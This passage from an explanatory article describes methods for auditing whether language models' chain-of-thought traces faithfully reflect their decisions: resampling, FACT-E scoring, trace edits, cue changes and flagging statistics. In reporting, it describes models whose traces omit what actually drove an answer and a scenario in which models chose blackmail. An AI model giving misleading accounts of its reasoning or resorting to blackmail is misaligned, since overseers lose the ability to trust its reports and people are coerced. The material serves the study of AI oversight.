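In a third experiment, Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview job applicants whose CVs differed only in the name and email address. The researchers sampled one continuation from each sentence of 500 traces per CV version, grouped similar sentences, and measured how much each group changed the rate of "yes" answers. When a trace contained the line "Therefore, the answer is no", the answer was "no" 99% of the time, but the line had almost no effect because the earlier text had already determined the decision. Entropy and mutual information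 would not show this difference between predicting an answer and changing it.

However, they chose eight prompts where the decision varied from run to run, because the method depends on that variation. If a model rejects an applicant in every run whatever it writes, resampling its sentences will show no effect. The user has to change the question instead.

### Checking whether one step supports the next

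A trace can also contain steps that look connected but aren't. Asking a language model to check these connections is unreliable because models tend to rate their own text favorably. *FACT-E* (Sun, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) tries to cancel this bias by having the model compare two continuations, both in its own style.

They cut a trace after some step and keep the original continuation. The model then writes a second continuation with a deliberate error, such as a wrong operation or a contradiction, and judges which of the two follows better from the steps before the cut. In one example, angle D of a right triangle has a sine of 0.7, and the side opposite it has length 7. The original continuation divides 7 by 0.7 to get a hypotenuse of 10, then finds √51 for the remaining side. The continuation with the error treats the remaining side as the hypotenuse and gives 10.

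The final score has two parts:

faithfulness = share of comparisons in which the model prefers the original

score = faithfulness × the model's confidence that the trace leads to the correct answer

A five-step trace has four places to cut, so five kinds of error give 20 comparisons. If the model rates the original higher in 16 of them and its confidence is 0.90, the score is 16/20 × 0.90 = 0.72.

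Sun and colleagues describe the injected error as an instrumental variable, a tool from statistics for estimating a cause's effect when hidden factors influence both cause and outcome. The term fits loosely, since the calculation is only a comparison with a control that contains the error. The control is still sensible, because any tendency of the model to assign higher probability to text in its own style applies to both continuations.

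The main test of the FACT-E score was using it to choose among several traces. On the MATH-500 problems, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy was 78.7% with an ordinary trace, 82.8% with voting and 86.6% with FACT-E. The gains were uneven, and Qwen3-14B did slightly worse on the same problems with FACT-E (92.9%) than with an ordinary trace (93.2%).

FACT-E does not test whether the steps produced the answer. If a model recalled that 391 is not prime and then wrote a correct factorisation, it would score very well, because each step supports the next. In Liu and colleagues' terms, FACT-E measures semantic dependence, meaning which steps justify which others, while faithfulness also requires the model's predictions to depend on those steps.

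### Why an edit can mislead

Editing a trace creates text that the model might never have written, and the model may respond to the oddness as much as to the content. In the blackmail scenario, Macar and colleagues inserted sentences expressing doubt or ethical concerns. Handwritten sentences and sentences from other traces barely changed the blackmail rate. Sentences with similar meanings that the model produced at that point had much larger effects, sometimes eliminating blackmail. A handwritten edit that changes nothing is therefore poor evidence that a trace doesn't matter.

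Editing a trace can also exaggerate how much the answer depends on the written steps. In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) had small Qwen3 models look up chains of two to six facts about invented words and write down each step. The researchers then replaced the word in one step with another that led to a known, different answer. Qwen3-4B gave that answer after 88.2% of these edits. When the researchers left the text unchanged and instead copied in activations from a run where the model had written the other word, it gave the predicted answer in only 76.9% of cases.

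They conclude that text edits overstate how much the model relies on its steps, especially on the easiest problems, where the gap was 20 points. One possible reason is that the model can see the edited word and go along with it. But some of the gap may arise because the activation method is a weaker intervention. When they used it to change the underlying fact in the prompt, which the answer must depend on, the answer changed to match only 83% of the time.

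The model may also correct an error introduced by an edit. If someone changes "17 × 4 = 68" to "17 × 4 = 58", a capable model might notice the mistake and still answer 408. The answer would then stay the same because the model can multiply, even though it read the trace. Lanham and colleagues put mistakes into traces and let the model continue. In one algebra problem, the mistake led to 6%, which wasn't among the options, and the model chose 4.67%, although the correct answer, 7.2%, was slightly closer. On easy science questions, mistakes seldom changed the answer.

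Deleting a step has the same problem, since a model that can redo the work doesn't need the step. This is probably why the step-removal score was inversely related to the human labels on labelled traces. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) distinguishes deleting text, which tests whether the model needs its trace, from inserting an error, which tests whether a wrong trace constrains what comes next. A model may not need its trace but still be constrained by a wrong one. This was true of some of the models that Cox and colleagues tested, where dots barely changed the answers but misleading traces changed many.

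### An audit that needs only samples

A user can combine these comparisons to audit a single question. The design below is original, and no published study seems to have tested its four checks together. In a full run, the model generates a new trace before answering, while in a short call it generates only an answer, following text that the user supplies.

| Check | Full runs | Short calls | Short calls with log-probabilities |
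|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the question 20 times | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Keep three of the traces and sample ten answers after each | 0 | 30 | 3 |
| Cut those traces at five points and sample ten answers at each cut | 0 | 150 | 15 |
| Ask 20 times with a suspected cue changed and 20 times with a harmless edit | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 60 | 180 | 18 |

The audit takes 240 calls, or 78 if the interface returns log-probabilities and the answer is a single token. By comparison, sampling 100 continuations from each sentence of a 50-sentence trace would take 5,000 calls.

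Asking the same question repeatedly gives the baseline distribution of answers. Any one answer is more likely to be wrong if the answers vary, but their agreement is no evidence of whether the stated reasoning produced them.

**Keeping the trace** tests whether the answer follows the written conclusion. If a trace ends in 408 and the model often answers 398, something outside the stated conclusion is affecting the answer. The two usually agree, but this is weak evidence that the reasoning produced the answer, since the model can copy the answer from the trace.

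**Cutting the trace** at different points shows when the answer settles. If the answer changes partway through, that is evidence that it wasn't fixed from the start. As with the early-answering test, an answer that stays the same throughout could come from a hint, from memory or from an easy calculation.

**Changing a cue** is the most informative check because it can work even when all the answers agree. Suppose the prompt includes "I think it's 398". The user removes that line in one set of runs and replaces it with something irrelevant, such as "I think it's raining", in another. If removing the line shifts the answers much more than expected by chance, judging by the difference between the original and irrelevant versions, and the traces don't mention the suggestion, the traces omit something that influenced the answer.

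Removing the line and replacing it with an irrelevant one both take away the suggestion, so the harmless edit should keep the suggestion and change something else, such as the greeting or the spacing. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) uses this kind of control for images. The same software that removes an object also redraws the picture with an instruction to preserve its content, which shows how much the redrawing alone affects the result.

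A user can also change the fact that the trace cites as its reason. In the earlier loan example, the model always cites the applicant's income, so the user can raise that income well above the level that the trace treats as acceptable. If the model still rejects the application every time, and now cites something else, income probably wasn't decisive. If changing only the postcode then leads to approval, the evidence for that conclusion is stronger. Pres and colleagues take this approach, treating a model's account of itself as a claim to check against its behaviour on related inputs.

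An auditor with many similar cases can combine them. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) describes an automated version that writes two variants of each input, one that strengthens a suspected factor and one that weakens it. It then applies McNemar's test, which counts only the pairs where the decision differs. If only the strengthened variant gets a "yes" in 20 pairs and only the weakened one does in six, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. A split of 13 and 13 has as many changed decisions but is no evidence of bias.

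Testing more factors makes a false positive more likely. At the usual 5% threshold, ten irrelevant factors have about a 40% chance of producing at least one apparent effect. Testing also misses any factor that nobody thinks to change.

Because their access is limited, users of the leading commercial models can run only the first and last checks, and they can compare the results only with the visible response or a summary of the reasoning.

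### How often a flag would be right

Running 240 calls on every question would take a lot of compute, so an auditor might first use a signal that needs fewer calls, such as answer entropy, to decide which traces to examine. Whether that helps depends on how common unfaithful traces are. The rates in this example are illustrative, not measured.

Suppose 15% of traces are unfaithful, and the signal flags 60% of those but also 35% of the faithful ones. Among 1,000 traces:

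| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful | 90 | 60 | 150 |
| Faithful | about 298 | about 552 | 850 |
| Total | about 388 | about 612 | 1,000 |

Only 90 of the 388 flagged traces, or about 23%, are unfaithful. That is better than the 15% expected from choosing traces at random. About 10% of the unflagged traces are also unfaithful.

Reducing false alarms would help more than catching more unfaithful traces. If the signal flagged 90% of unfaithful traces and still flagged 35% of faithful ones, 31% of the traces it flagged would be unfaithful. If it still caught 60% of unfaithful traces but flagged 5% of faithful ones, that share would be 68%.

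The weak signal could still save money as a filter. Running each of 1,000 questions 20 times, then making the other 220 calls only for the 388 questions it flags, would take about 105,000 calls instead of 240,000. But the audit would miss the 60 unfaithful traces that the signal doesn't flag, and if the signal is answer entropy, these will tend to be the ones with the most consistent answers.
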